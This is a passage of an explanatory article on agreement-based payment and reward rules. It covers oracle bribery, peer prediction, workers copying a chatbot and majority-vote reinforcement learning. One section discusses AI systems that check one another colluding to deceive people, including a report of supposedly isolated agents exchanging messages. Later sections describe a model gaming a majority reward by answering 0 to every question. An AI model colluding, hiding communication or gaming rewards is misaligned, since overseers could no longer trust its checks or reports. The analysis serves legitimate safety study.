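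Voters could organise against the briber by agreeing that 50 of 101 will take the bribe and 51 will vote for the truth. The truth then wins and the briber owes €55. But each of the 51 would earn more by being one of the 50, so the voters need a way to enforce the agreement. Another defence is to allow appeals. Kleros, an arbitration service on Ethereum, lets the losing side appeal to a jury of twice as many members plus one. A briber who starts with three jurors then has to be able to pay 7, 15, 31 and so on. Appeals make the attack impractical for anyone without a great deal of money, but they also cost money to run.

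Defenders also argue that voters who corrupt an oracle destroy the value of their own tokens. This should deter someone who owns a large share, but a small holder's vote hardly affects whether the attack succeeds, so they lose little more by taking the bribe than by refusing it.

Manipulation can be hard to tell from caution, as a March 2025 dispute on the betting site Polymarket shows. Traders had wagered about $7 million on whether Ukraine would agree to a minerals deal with Donald Trump before April. UMA, the voting oracle that settles Polymarket's disputes, decided that Ukraine had agreed, although Ukraine and the United States had not signed a deal. Polymarket said the result contradicted its own clarification of the question but gave no refunds.

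Cointelegraph reported two explanations at the time. One user accused a large holder of casting about five million tokens, roughly a quarter of the vote, from three accounts. Another denied that there had been an attack and said that UMA's regular large voters had wanted to collect their rewards and avoid fines. A quarter of the vote could not have won by itself, so other voters must have chosen the same answer in either case. Under the payment rule, voters who expected that answer to win had a reason to choose it, whether or not they believed it.

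### Collusion among AI instances

AI systems that check one another's work could also collude. Eric Drexler argues in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that developers can make this unlikely. They can use systems with different training, knowledge and tasks, prevent them from communicating or remembering earlier interactions, and reward some of them for finding faults in the others' answers. To deceive people under these conditions, the systems would have to recognise a shared opportunity and settle on the same plan without discussing it, and a single system that didn't take part could expose the rest.

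Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of advanced AI, argues in *AGI Ruin* (2022) that setting AI systems against one another stops working once they can reason about each other's code. Each could then predict what the others would do and act on that prediction, so sufficiently intelligent systems could behave as a single agent without exchanging messages.

The disagreement is partly about how capable the systems are, and Drexler's safeguards could work for weaker systems even if Yudkowsky is right about much stronger ones. It also depends on how similar the systems are. Suppose each of nine systems has a 30% chance of joining in a deception. All nine would join only about once in 50,000 cases if they decide independently, but 30% of the time if they are copies that always decide alike.

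Drexler's argument also depends on someone investigating when one system dissents, whereas a majority vote overrules the dissenter. With the same nine independent systems, at least five would join the collusion and win the vote in 9.9% of cases. A requester worried about collusion should therefore treat a lone dissent as a reason for an audit, as Belenkiy and colleagues do with disagreements between contractors. Repeated runs of one model fit Drexler's conditions poorly because they share their training and usually their instructions. They may also choose the same answer without needing to predict one another.

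Keeping instances from communicating can be difficult. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in August 2026 that supposedly isolated OpenAI agents had exchanged messages.

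## Better agreement-based payments, and how people respond to them

Paying for agreement rewards workers for giving the answer they expect from others, which may differ from the answer they believe. *Peer prediction* is a family of payment rules designed to make honest reporting pay best. The requester still scores each answer only against other workers' answers, and so doesn't need an audit.

### When the expected answer pays best

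Suppose contractors are asked to check whether invoices are duplicates, and 10% of the invoices are. A contractor who checks is right 80% of the time, whether or not the invoice is a duplicate, and contractors err independently. The requester pays a contractor €1 each time their answer matches the answer of one other randomly chosen contractor.

A contractor who checks 1,000 invoices will find 260 apparent duplicates, of which 80 are real and 180 are false alarms. A second contractor who checks the same 260 will call 100 of them duplicates, or 38.5%. A contractor who finds an apparent duplicate therefore earns 38 cents on average by reporting it and 62 cents by saying the invoice is not a duplicate.

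Contractors earn less by checking here, even if checking takes no effort. When everyone else is honest, a contractor who checks and reports honestly matches 68% of the time, while one who always answers "not a duplicate" matches 74%. If everyone gives that answer, they all earn the full €1.

The false denials matter because the requester wants to combine the contractors' findings. An invoice that one contractor has flagged is only 31% likely to be a duplicate, but the likelihood rises to 88% if three contractors independently flag it. If all three give the safe answer, the requester never learns that the invoice is probably a duplicate.

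As in the creased invoice example, even a contractor who is certain of the right answer can earn more by reporting the mistake they expect from others. Faltings, Pu and colleagues (2014) write in *Incentives to Counter Bias in Human Computation* that simple agreement pay works when each worker thinks their own answer is also the one another worker is most likely to give. They mention the ESP game, in which two players score by giving a picture the same label. Players learned to enter very common labels, so the game's designers made those labels "taboo words" that earned nothing.

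### Paying more for rarer answers

Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser introduced peer prediction in 2005. Their method sets payments so that honesty is an equilibrium, but the requester has to know how likely each answer is and how one worker's answer predicts another's.

Faltings and colleagues use a simpler rule, the *Peer Truth Serum*. A worker who gives answer x and matches another worker receives

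c / R(x)

where R(x) is the share of earlier answers that were x, and c sets the overall level of pay. In the example, contractors have answered "duplicate" 26% of the time and "not a duplicate" 74% of the time. If c is 74 cents, a match on "not a duplicate" pays €1 and a match on "duplicate" pays €2.85. A contractor who has found a duplicate now earns €1.09 on average by reporting it and 62 cents by denying it. One who has found no duplicate earns 78 cents by saying so and 62 cents by lying.

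The rule requires only that finding an answer raises a worker's estimate of how many others will give it proportionally more than the estimate for any other answer. The worker doesn't have to think that most others will agree. For example, when a contractor finds a duplicate, the chance that another contractor will report one rises from 26% to 38.5%, and the chance of the opposite answer falls.

A worker who checks honestly earns 86 cents on average, and one who always gives the same answer earns 74 cents if the others are honest. The difference is less than the 20 cents' worth of effort that checking takes, so the requester has to raise all the payments by about 60% to make checking worthwhile.

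The rule also lets contractors profit from shirking. If they all always answer "duplicate", each earns €2.85 per invoice. Faltings and colleagues cite a proof that any rule comparing a worker with a single other worker on the same task has an equilibrium like this, in which always giving the same answer pays more than honesty. They suggest calculating R from a group of similar tasks and keeping it secret, so workers can't tell which answer is rare.

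### Subtracting the agreement expected by chance

Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013), in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency*, remove the profit from constant answers by comparing workers on more than one task. For questions with two answers, their simplest version works like this:

1. Pick a task that two workers have both done. Let A be 1 if their answers match and 0 if they don't.
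2. Pick another task that the first worker has done, and a different one that the second has done. Let B be 1 if those two answers match and 0 if they don't.
3. Pay each worker β(A − B), where β is an amount large enough to cover the effort.

Two contractors who always answer "not a duplicate" match in both steps and earn nothing. If one does this and the other is honest, they match 74% of the time in each step, so the average payment is again zero. Answering by coin toss also earns nothing on average, however biased the coin is.

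Two honest contractors match on 68% of shared invoices. On unrelated invoices they match only when both happen to give the same answer, which has a probability of 0.26² + 0.74², or 61.5%. Each therefore earns 6.5% of β on average. More generally, if two workers are right with probabilities p and q, and a share h of the invoices are duplicates, the average payment is

2β(2p − 1)(2q − 1)h(1 − h)

(The paper's version for equally accurate workers leaves out the factor of 2, which doesn't affect its conclusions.) A worker's pay rises with their accuracy, so the rule also rewards care. But if everyone reversed their answers, they would earn as much as if everyone were honest.

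Honest work is an equilibrium, and no other equilibrium pays more. Everyone giving a constant answer is also an equilibrium, because a worker who is the only one checking earns nothing by it, but it pays nothing. Dasgupta and Ghosh show that if payments are large enough, even a small chance of being paired with a trusted worker who answers honestly essentially leaves full effort and honest reporting as the only equilibrium. If one partner in ten is honest and the rest give constant answers, checking earns a tenth as much as before, and β has to be about €31 to cover 20 cents of effort. This arrangement resembles rare audits with large penalties.

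With honest partners, β has to be about €3.10, and a contractor can lose that much on a single invoice. Dasgupta and Ghosh suggest adding a constant so that no payment is negative. Each contractor would then receive about €3.30 on average for work that costs 20 cents, and a shirker would receive €3.10. β has to be this large partly because duplicates are rare, so most agreement is due to chance. If half of the invoices were duplicates, β would need to be only €1.11.

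The result also depends on workers caring only about their average pay. In the example, an honest contractor gains €3.10 on 26.2% of invoices and loses €3.10 on 19.7%, while one who always answers "not a duplicate" gains and loses that amount on 19.2% each. A contractor who mainly wants to avoid losses therefore does slightly better without checking. *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (2025) looks for rules under which an honest worker is at least as likely as a dishonest one to reach any given score, so that honesty would be the better choice whatever the worker's attitude to risk. It finds that this requires a relatively simple scoring rule.

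Dasgupta and Ghosh also assume that the tasks are alike, that workers who make an effort do better than a coin toss, and that workers don't know who else has done the same task.

### Answers that are nearly the same

If a task has more than two possible answers, paying for exact matches can reward workers for using only some of them. Suppose contractors rate each invoice's fraud risk as high, medium or low, and 20% of honest ratings are high, 20% are medium and 60% are low. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more or less often each pair of ratings occurs when two contractors rate the same invoice than when they rate unrelated ones.

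| First contractor's rating | Second: high | Second: medium | Second: low |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | +6 | +2 | −8 |
| Medium | +2 | +4 | −6 |
| Low | −8 | −6 | +14 |

Under the rule for exact matches, honest contractors earn the sum of the diagonal, 6 + 4 + 14, or 24% of β. If both report "high" whenever they think "medium", they also collect the two +2 entries and earn 28%. The requester can then no longer tell medium risk from high risk.

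Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues (2016), in *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction*, correct this with the *correlated agreement* rule. Each entry in the table is

Δ(i, j) = P(i, j) − P(i)P(j)

where P(i, j) is the probability that two honest workers give answers i and j to the same task, and P(i) is how often a worker gives answer i. The rule counts two answers as agreeing if their entry is positive, even when they are different. It then subtracts the same score for two unrelated tasks, as Dasgupta and Ghosh do. A high and a medium rating now count as agreeing, so honest contractors earn 28% of β and gain nothing by merging the ratings.

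Workers don't lose anything by merging high and medium in this example either. *The Limits of Multi-task Peer Prediction* (2021) states that, when a worker's partner is honest, honesty is strictly better than any other way of reporting if no two rows and no two columns of the table have the same pattern of signs. Here, the rows for high and medium have the same pattern. On a five-point scale where each grade is positively correlated only with itself and its neighbours, all the rows differ.

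Shnayder and colleagues examined 325,523 peer grades from 17 online courses. Paying for exact matches makes honesty the best strategy under a condition that held for about a third of the questions with three possible grades and none of those with more. That condition is more plausible when the answers are distinct and errors are spread evenly among them.

The requester needs to know which pairs of answers tend to occur together, but not how often. With many tasks, the requester can estimate which pairs these are from the workers' own reports. No combination of strategies pays more than honesty, and workers who make no effort earn nothing on average. Everyone giving a constant answer is still an equilibrium, but it pays nothing.

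### Asking workers to predict one another

Prelec (2004), in *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data*, takes a different approach, which needs only one question but many respondents. Each person gives an answer and also predicts what share of the others will give each possible answer. The *Bayesian truth serum* then rewards answers that turn out to be more common than people predicted. The score for an answer is

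ln(actual share / average predicted share)

where the average is a geometric mean. A second score rewards accurate predictions. If s is the actual share for an answer and y the respondent's prediction, this score is the sum of s ln(y/s) over all the answers, and it is highest when every prediction is exactly right.

Suppose a large group of contractors checks one invoice, with the same probabilities as before. Those who find a duplicate predict that 38.5% of the others will too, and those who don't find one predict 21.6%. The scores for each answer are as follows.

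| Answer | Score if the invoice is a duplicate | Score if it isn't | Average for a contractor who found a duplicate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate | +0.85 | −0.19 | +0.13 |
| Not a duplicate | −1.17 | +0.07 | −0.31 |

The contractor who found a duplicate still thinks the invoice probably isn't one and expects most others to report that it isn't. Reporting the duplicate pays better anyway because, if the invoice is a duplicate, far more people will report one than the group predicted. The Inverse Surprising Popularity method of Ai and colleagues uses a similar comparison to count votes rather than to set payments.

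The method doesn't require the requester to know any probabilities, but respondents must start from the same beliefs about how common each answer is. Respondents earn the most in the equilibrium where everyone is honest. If everyone gives the same answer and predicts that everyone will, the actual and predicted shares are both 100% and the score is zero. Dasgupta and Ghosh point out that this guarantee holds only as the number of respondents grows without limit, which is impractical when each one must be paid. A later version works with small groups, but it pays the maximum reward if everyone always gives the same answer.

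This table compares the payments in the duplicate-invoice example, leaving out the cost of effort and the second score of the Bayesian truth serum.

| Rule | What the requester needs | Everyone honest | Everyone gives the same answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple agreement | Two answers to one task | €0.68 | €1 |
| Peer Truth Serum | How common each answer has been | €0.86 | Up to €2.85 |
| Dasgupta and Ghosh, with β = €1 | Three or more similar tasks | €0.065 | €0 |
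| Bayesian truth serum | Many respondents and their predictions | 0.06 points | 0 points |

With only two answers, correlated agreement pays the same as the rule of Dasgupta and Ghosh.

### When rewarding agreement makes people more accurate

Experiments with paid workers suggest that simple agreement pay often works better than theory predicts. Faltings and colleagues describe two such studies. In the first, from 2011, Aaron Shaw, John Horton and Daniel Chen tested many incentive schemes on people classifying the content of a website, and schemes based on agreement were the most effective. Shaw and his colleagues concluded that workers judge more objectively when they think about how others would respond. In the second, people counted the nouns in a list of 30 words, and a bonus for matching one randomly chosen worker improved accuracy more than a bonus for matching the known right answer.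 Neither task had one answer that was much more common than the rest, so workers had no safe default.

Rao, Huang and Fu (2013), in *What Will Others Choose?*, also found that people did better when they tried to match others. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, viewed five photographs taken inside a building and, for each one, placed a pin on a floor plan to show where the photographer had stood. The researchers told one group that their pay depended on being close to the true location, and the other that it depended on being close to most other workers' pins. After the researchers removed careless entries, 41 workers remained in the first group and 43 in the second.

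The group rewarded for agreement was more accurate, and the difference was consistent across the photographs (p < 0.001). That test compares five photographs, all located by the same people, so it gives less assurance that another group of workers would behave the same way. The rewarded group's pins in the same part of the plan were also closer together, by more than a quarter on three of the photographs. Rao and colleagues could not tell whether the reward made people think harder or discouraged careless workers from taking the job.

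The fifth photograph showed none of the landmarks on the plan. Many workers saw an exit sign and placed their pins at an exit, although the sign only pointed the way to it. This was the most popular location in both groups, and a larger share of the group rewarded for agreement chose it. Some workers may have chosen it because they expected others to notice the sign and do the same, which agreement pay encourages.

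### Correcting a misleading hint

Faltings and colleagues created a shared bias among workers and tested whether better payments could overcome it. They asked workers to count the cameras, phones and binoculars in a photograph of a crowd. The correct count was 34. They told some workers that such images had 60 on average, told others that the average was 34, and gave the rest no hint. Each of 14 combinations of hint and payment had about 100 tasks before the researchers excluded workers who had already seen the photograph. The table shows how far the average count was from 34.

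| Payment | No hint | Hint of 60 | Hint of 34 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat 5 cents | 1.07 | 5.63 | 2.94 |
| Bonus for a "reasonable" count | 2.25 | 6.66 | 9.10 |
| Bonus for matching another worker | 0.35 | 3.34 | 2.42 |
| Peer Truth Serum | not tested | 0.80 | 2.17 |
| Bayesian truth serum | 7.23 | 11.74 | 8.16 |

The Peer Truth Serum reduced the error caused by the false hint by about 86% compared with flat pay, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.009). Its advantage over the simple matching bonus was less certain (p = 0.06). Faltings and colleagues simplified the formula so that workers could understand it. A match close to the average in the hint earned a 1-cent bonus, and any other match earned 6 cents.

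The size of the improvement depends on the comparison. In another test with flat pay of 1 cent, the same as the base pay in the bonus schemes, the false hint caused an error of only 2.84. The Peer Truth Serum's error was 72% lower than that. The requester also has to know in advance which answer workers are biased towards, in order to pay less for that answer. The experimenters knew because they had planted the hint. When the hint was true, the rule made no significant difference.

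The Bayesian truth serum did worst with a false hint or no hint, apparently because workers found it confusing. The share who called the task difficult rose from 9% to 28.5%, and the share who found the instructions clear fell from 95% to 78%.

The Bayesian truth serum has done better in surveys. *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum* reports studies in which people said which brand names and scientific terms they recognised, a third of which were made up. The scoring heavily penalised people who claimed to recognise the made-up items, and paying by score made answers more truthful. In a separate survey, psychologists were more likely to admit to questionable research practices when this method determined their reward. These surveys asked people about things they already knew, whereas counting objects in a crowd takes effort and leaves room for honest mistakes.

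### When people learn to coordinate

*Trick or Treat* (Gao, Mao and colleagues, 2014) reports the clearest failure of peer prediction. In the experiment, 1,988 people on Mechanical Turk played 861 games. In each round, the computer picked one of two houses with equal probability and gave every player a sweet from it. One house gave out M&M's 20% of the time and the other 70%, and the rest were gummy bears. Each player saw only their own sweet, could report either kind, and earned an amount that depended on the others' reports. Groups of three or four played for 20 or 30 rounds and could see a summary of earlier reports, but couldn't talk.

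Gao and colleagues tried four payment rules, and honesty was an equilibrium under all of them.

| Rule | Average pay if all are honest | Pay if all report the same sweet | Result by the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.91 | $1.50 for M&M's, $1.20 for gummy bears | About 46% of groups always reported M&M's |
| 2 | $0.98 | $1.50 for either | 36% of groups always reported gummy bears |
| 3 | $0.90 | $0.80 | Under 5% of groups settled on fixed reports |
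| 4 | $0.50 | $0.15 | Under 2% of groups always reported the same sweet |

Every player ended up honest in at most about 5% of groups under the first two rules, and in none under the last two. Under the fourth rule, this happened even though honesty paid more than three times as much as everyone giving the same answer. Players avoided the unprofitable constant answers, but most didn't switch to honesty, and only 16% were honest throughout.

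In a fifth version, each person played alone for a flat 90 cents a round, and two thirds were honest the whole time. Gao and colleagues suggest that honesty was the easiest choice when pay didn't depend on the answer, and that the payment rules prompted people to look for strategies. They conclude that peer prediction may do harm when honesty takes about as much effort as gaming the rule. But the flat-pay players also had no partners to coordinate with and saw no one else's reports, so the payment rule may not explain the whole difference.

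The game differed from ordinary paid work in two important ways. Seeing the sweet took no effort, so flat pay gave players no reason to shirk, whereas it would if they had to read an invoice. The players also stayed in the same group for many rounds, which gave them time to find a shared answer. A requester can make coordination harder by changing partners on every task and keeping other workers' answers secret. The experiment shows that making a constant answer unprofitable may not be enough to make people honest. It didn't test rules that compare answers across several tasks, such as those of Dasgupta and Ghosh or Shnayder and colleagues, so it doesn't show whether those rules would fail.

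People don't always respond to payment rules as theory predicts. In theory, flat pay gives workers no reason to be honest, but most people in the sweets game were honest anyway. The Bayesian truth serum should reward honesty, but it can't influence workers as intended if they don't understand it. Lehmann (2024) reviewed more than 25 methods for encouraging truthful answers and found "limited and generally weak" evidence of their effect on behaviour. Most were too complex to explain easily to participants, and Lehmann suggests that simple, intuitive methods may be easier to test and use. For a requester hiring people, a plain bonus for matching another worker is a reasonable first choice if the task has no obvious default answer. If it has one, paying less for matches on that answer is easy to explain and has some experimental support.

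### When workers share a chatbot or its errors

Peer prediction rules pay for any agreement beyond chance, whatever causes it, so workers can earn more by coordinating on something other than the right answer. Shnayder and colleagues credit this objection to a later paper by Gao and others. For example, contractors could answer "duplicate" whenever the invoice number is odd. They would agree on every shared invoice and on half of the unrelated ones, so Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule would pay them 50% of β, compared with 6.5% for honest checking.

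Strangers are unlikely to both think of using the invoice number, but they may well use the same chatbot. Suppose a chatbot gives everyone the same answer and is right on 80% of invoices, as is a contractor who checks. Two contractors who copy it always agree on shared invoices and agree on 61.5% of unrelated ones, so they earn 38.5% of β, about six times as much as two honest contractors. If the chatbot's errors are unrelated to the contractors' own, copying is more profitable than checking even when only one contractor in ten copies. A contractor who copies then earns 9.7% of β on average, while one who checks earns 6.5% and has to do the work.

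Ordinary audits would miss the copying, so the requester would need the test tasks described earlier, which reveal a chatbot's characteristic mistakes. Otherwise the payments will lead more and more workers to copy the chatbot.

A requester can also use these rules to score AI models instead of paying people. *Incentives for Federated Learning* (2020) builds on correlated agreement to reward participants in federated learning, where separate parties train a model together, each on its own data. It treats each participant's answer as a noisy observation of the right label, which is difficult with language models because they share much of the noise.

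Suppose a requester has no labelled invoices and wants to rank three models by how well they agree with one another beyond chance. The first two are each right 80% of the time, and their errors have a correlation of 0.4, which is about what Kohli measured. The third is right 90% of the time, and its errors are unrelated to theirs. Under Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule, the first two agree on 80.8% of shared invoices and score 19.3% with each other. Each scores 8.6% with the third. The first two therefore average 14.0% each and the third averages 8.6%, so the requester would rank the most accurate model last.

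The ranking would be the same if half of the invoices were duplicates. If all three pairs had an error correlation of 0.4, the best model would still come last with 10% duplicates but first with 50%. Shared errors can make the ranking wrong, and the requester can't tell from the scores alone whether they have.

The guarantee these rules offer therefore fails when workers share errors, because the proofs assume that workers' answers are related only through what each learns from the task. Learning from past answers doesn't fix this for correlated agreement, which would treat a common mistake as a sign of good work. Shnayder and colleagues mention checking a random sample of answers against the truth as another way to encourage effort. When the workers are models, the requester could also use that sample to rank them by accuracy, without peer scores.

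## Training a model to agree with the majority

A developer who has many questions but no answers can train a model by rewarding agreement between its own samples. Zuo and colleagues introduced this method in 2025 and called it *test-time reinforcement learning* because it trains the model on the test questions, without the answers. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Liao, Röhrich and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure.

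1. Sample many answers to a question from the model, typically 64.
2. Take the most frequent answer as the provisional label.
3. Give a reward of 1 to each sample that matches the label and 0 to the rest.
4. Update the model so that rewarded samples become more likely and the others less likely.
5. Repeat with the updated model, which produces new samples and a new vote.

Researchers call this a majority vote, but step 2 is a plurality vote.

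A common way to do step 4 is to compare each reward with the average for that question. Suppose the model reads the creased invoice eight times. Four samples give 4,310, three give the correct total of 4,810 and one gives 4,870. The average reward is 0.5, so each 4,310 sample scores +0.5 and the others score −0.5. The update makes 4,310 more likely and the correct total less likely. If all eight samples agree, every reward equals the average, so the vote has no effect on the model.

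### How far the model resembles a group of paid workers

The method amounts to pay-majority without audits, with reward in place of pay. If every sample gives the same wrong answer, each receives the full reward, as in the equilibrium where every worker shirks.

However, contractors each choose what to do, whereas copies of a model share one set of parameters (the numbers that determine the model's behaviour), so an update changes every copy at once. A made-up answer that only one copy gives still gets no reward. But if a made-up answer wins the vote on some questions, the update can make that answer more common on others, including questions where no copy had given it before.

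A contractor shirks to save effort, but rewarding a model for matching the majority can favour shirking even if it saves no work. Samples that attempt a question often disagree, so the model can get a higher reward by returning the same fixed answer every time. If honest samples match the leading answer 60% of the time, their average reward is 0.6, compared with 1 for a fixed answer.

### Why the leading answer takes over

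Suppose the model has a 50% chance of reading the creased invoice as 4,310, a 40% chance of reading it as 4,810 and a 10% chance of reading it as 4,870. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose also that 4,310 wins every vote and that each update doubles its odds.

| Updates | 4,310 (wrong) | 4,810 (right) | 4,870 (wrong) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 40% | 10% |
| 1 | 66.7% | 26.7% | 6.7% |
| 2 | 80% | 16% | 4% |
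| 3 | 88.9% | 8.9% | 2.2% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 0.08% | 0.02% |

If the model had started with 4,810 at 50% and 4,310 at 40%, the same process would have made it almost certain of the right total.

Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025) state as a proposition in *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* that if training rewards the most frequent answer among the samples, the probability of the model's most likely answer converges to 1. If that answer is wrong, the reward keeps rising while the model gets worse.

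With a limited number of samples, the leading answer doesn't always win the vote. In the example, the right total would win about 20% of first votes with 64 samples, if a coin toss settles ties. After one doubling, it would win well under 0.1% of votes. Real updates are much smaller, so the right total would have more chances to win, but the wrong one would still become more common on average.

The proposition covers one question at a time. In practice, a model trains on many questions, and learning from one can change its answers to another.

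### The first gains

Zuo and colleagues reported that training raised the accuracy of a 64-sample vote by Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500 from 66.4% to 85.2%. A single answer from the trained model was also right more often than the original model's vote. If training had only moved the model's answers to each question towards the original majority answer, single answers couldn't have passed 66.4%, so the model must have learned something from one question that helped with others.

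*From the Inside Out* (Yang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) compares majority labels with true answers for another model, Qwen2.5-7B. The table shows the accuracy of single answers on three mathematics tests.

| Test | Before training | Trained on majority labels | Trained on true answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 7.5% | 22.1% | 62.7% |
| AMC | 33.1% | 52.3% | 82.6% |
| MATH-500 | 59.1% | 80.4% | 90.8% |

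Training on majority labels produced about two thirds of the gain from training on true answers on MATH-500, but only about a quarter on the harder AIME problems, where the majority is wrong more often. The model trained on the test questions themselves, so the last column may include answers it had memorised and is better read as an upper limit than as a measure of improved reasoning.

Gains may be much smaller on new questions than on those used for training. Liao and colleagues report that Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small Meta model, rose from 43.9% to 61.6% on MATH-500 after training on that test's questions with majority labels. When Zhang and colleagues used a separate set of training questions, the same model rose only from 47.0% to 51.0%. Majority labels worked almost as well as true answers, which took it to 51.8%. The two experiments also used different training algorithms and test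 settings, which may explain some of the difference. But a company that wants a model to read next month's invoices should probably expect a gain closer to the smaller one.

Some improvement may also come from learning how to present an answer. Qwen3-4B's score on AIME 2024 rose from 0% to 36.4% in tests by Liao and colleagues, who limited each response to 2,560 tokens (words or pieces of words). The initial zero suggests that the model often reached the token limit or gave its answer in a form the grading program couldn't read.

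### Collapse onto one answer

Shafayat and colleagues (2025) found that a model trained to agree with the majority can improve at first and then collapse. Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, tested how widely this happens, using 1,024 training questions and a majority vote of 16 samples. Only models that had already received extra mathematical training kept their gains. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct got worse at mathematics even as its training reward rose.

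Qwen2.5-3B improved on science questions for a while but collapsed after about 500 updates. By update 846, it answered 0 to every question, and because all the samples agreed, each earned the full reward. On a question about preparing a sugar solution, it correctly calculated that 68.4 grams of sucrose were needed, then gave 0 as its final answer. It also derived the right formula for the maximum speed of a wheel, then answered 0.

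Zhang and colleagues had warned of this in June 2025, writing that a model could exploit majority voting by answering 0 to every mathematics problem. The reward depends only on the final answer, so a correct solution gets no reward if the other samples answer 0. The answer 0 may have first won votes on hard questions where the other answers were scattered, then spread to easier ones because the model uses the same parameters for both.

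Agreement is therefore a poor measure of progress. Yang and colleagues tracked the share of samples that gave the leading answer while Qwen2.5-7B trained on AIME problems. This share rose much faster with majority labels than with true answers. Accuracy levelled off once the share neared its maximum, at around update 125. A developer without any labels can still check whether the same answer wins the vote on unrelated questions, which would be suspicious.

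### Why wrong votes may do little harm

Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) give the strongest defence of majority rewards in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*. They argue that looking at one question at a time is misleading because each update combines changes from many questions. In updates based on 64 to 128 questions, they found that a question's own contribution accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's answers to it. A wrong label therefore has little effect on the model's answers to its own question. The danger is that wrong labels on different questions might all push the model in the same direction.

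Suppose a developer trains a model on the majority's readings of 1,000 invoices, and the majority misreads 400 of them. If the errors have unrelated causes, such as a crease on one invoice and a coffee stain on another, their effects on the model largely cancel out. The effects of the correct labels add up, because they all favour accurate reading. But if all 400 errors come from a typeface in which 8 looks like 3, their effects also add up, and the model learns to misread that typeface.

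This differs from error correlation between workers, which concerns a single task. Every copy of the model might misread a particular invoice in the same way, yet these errors could still cancel out across many invoices.

Wilson and colleagues express the argument as a formula. Let R be the size of the part of the update that points in a wrong direction, relative to the update that true answers would give. Then

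R² = wk² · (1 + (wB − 1)h) / (1 + (B − 1)g)

B is the number of questions in the update, and w is the share of them where the majority is wrong. A typical error is k times the size of a typical correct contribution. The quantity g measures how much the correct contributions from different questions point the same way, and h measures the same for errors. The paper measured g at about 0.02 for one model on questions where the majority was right. With that value, w = 40% and k = 1, the formula gives these values of R.

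| Questions per update | Unrelated errors (h = 0) | Errors as aligned as correct contributions (h = 0.02) |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.55 | 0.58 |
| 256 | 0.26 | 0.45 |
| 4,096 | 0.07 | 0.40 |
| No limit | 0 | 0.40 |

A large enough batch of questions removes the problem when errors are unrelated, even if the majority is often wrong, but adding questions can't bring R below 0.40 when errors are shared.

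To test whether real errors cancel out, Wilson and colleagues took samples from five Qwen and Llama models and scored the same samples against both majority labels and true answers. They compared the directions of the resulting updates on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. Even two updates based on true answers scored only 0.37 to 0.84 if they used different questions. An update from majority labels and one from true answers, again on different questions, scored 0.36 to 0.83. After correcting for the random choice of questions, the similarity was between 0.99 and 1.02, which is indistinguishable from 1. (Sampling error can push the estimate above 1.)

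They then deliberately corrupted the true rewards. Reversing 20% of the rewards at random left the direction of the update unchanged, but reversing 20% by a rule that favoured short responses lowered its similarity with the correct update to 0.29. At about 30%, the rule produced an update that pointed slightly away from the correct one, while random reversals still did not measurably harm the update's direction.

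Wilson and colleagues also trained two copies of Qwen3-4B on the same questions, one with majority labels and one with true answers. Before training, the model's majority answer was wrong on 66 of the hardest MATH-500 problems. After 20 updates with majority labels, it was right on 13 of them, about three times as many as resampling alone would change. The training did not include these problems, so the improvement must have come from training on other questions. Over all of MATH-500, accuracy rose by the following amounts.

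| Training labels | Gain for a single answer | Gain for a vote of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Majority | 23.7 points | 2.6 points |
| True answers | 26.2 points | 9.9 points |

Training on majority labels improved the accuracy of a single sample by about 90% as much as training on true answers did, but improved the accuracy of a vote by only about a quarter as much. A requester who already takes a vote of 64 samples would benefit from this training mainly by being able to buy fewer samples.

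Experiments by Rahman and colleagues partly support the argument. The researchers replaced some of the true labels with the model's most common wrong answers. On mathematics and science, Qwen models kept improving with up to 70% of the labels wrong, but Llama models did worse once half were wrong. The wrong labels stayed fixed during training, so the model couldn't make them more common by changing its answers.

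A developer could similarly collect all the majority labels before training starts. However, Wilson and colleagues found that labels from the untrained model were nearly as accurate as labels from the current model but gave much less of the correct update.

The collapse onto 0 doesn't contradict this defence, because an error repeated on every question is the kind that doesn't cancel. The defence shows that majority rewards can move a model in the right direction at first, but it gives little assurance about long training runs. Wilson and colleagues trained only one model, from a family that improves even with rewards unrelated to correctness, and reported results for only 20 updates. Over the nine updates they checked for this, errors built up slightly faster than unrelated errors would. They also warn that training repeatedly on the same questions could let errors accumulate. Test-time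 reinforcement learning repeats questions in this way on small tests, and Liao and colleagues went through the 30 AIME problems 80 times.

### Checking votes with a program

Liao and colleagues reduce wrong labels by giving more votes to samples that pass a check. A second model turns each sample's reasoning into a short Python program, runs it and compares the result with the sample's answer. If a verified sample counts as three votes, for example, two verified samples outvote four or five unverified ones. The table shows accuracy after training with ordinary votes and with checked votes.

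| Model | AIME 2024, ordinary | AIME 2024, checked | MATH-500, ordinary | MATH-500, checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 15.8% | 20.8% | 73.0% | 74.6% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 3.5% | 4.1% | 63.2% | 65.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 36.4% | 40.0% | 88.4% | 89.5% |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 7.5% | 8.3% | 40.0% | 42.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 13.3% | 17.1% | 61.6% | 63.3% |

Checking also helped all five models on AMC. The largest gain, which the paper describes as 31.6%, is five percentage points, or one and a half AIME problems. On MATH-500, most of the gains were smaller than the variation between test runs, but their consistency suggests that checking helps a little.

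A program can catch faulty arithmetic, but it may repeat a misunderstanding of the question. If the sample uses 4,310 where the question gives 4,810, a program that adds up the sample's figures will produce the same wrong total.

### Filtering the votes

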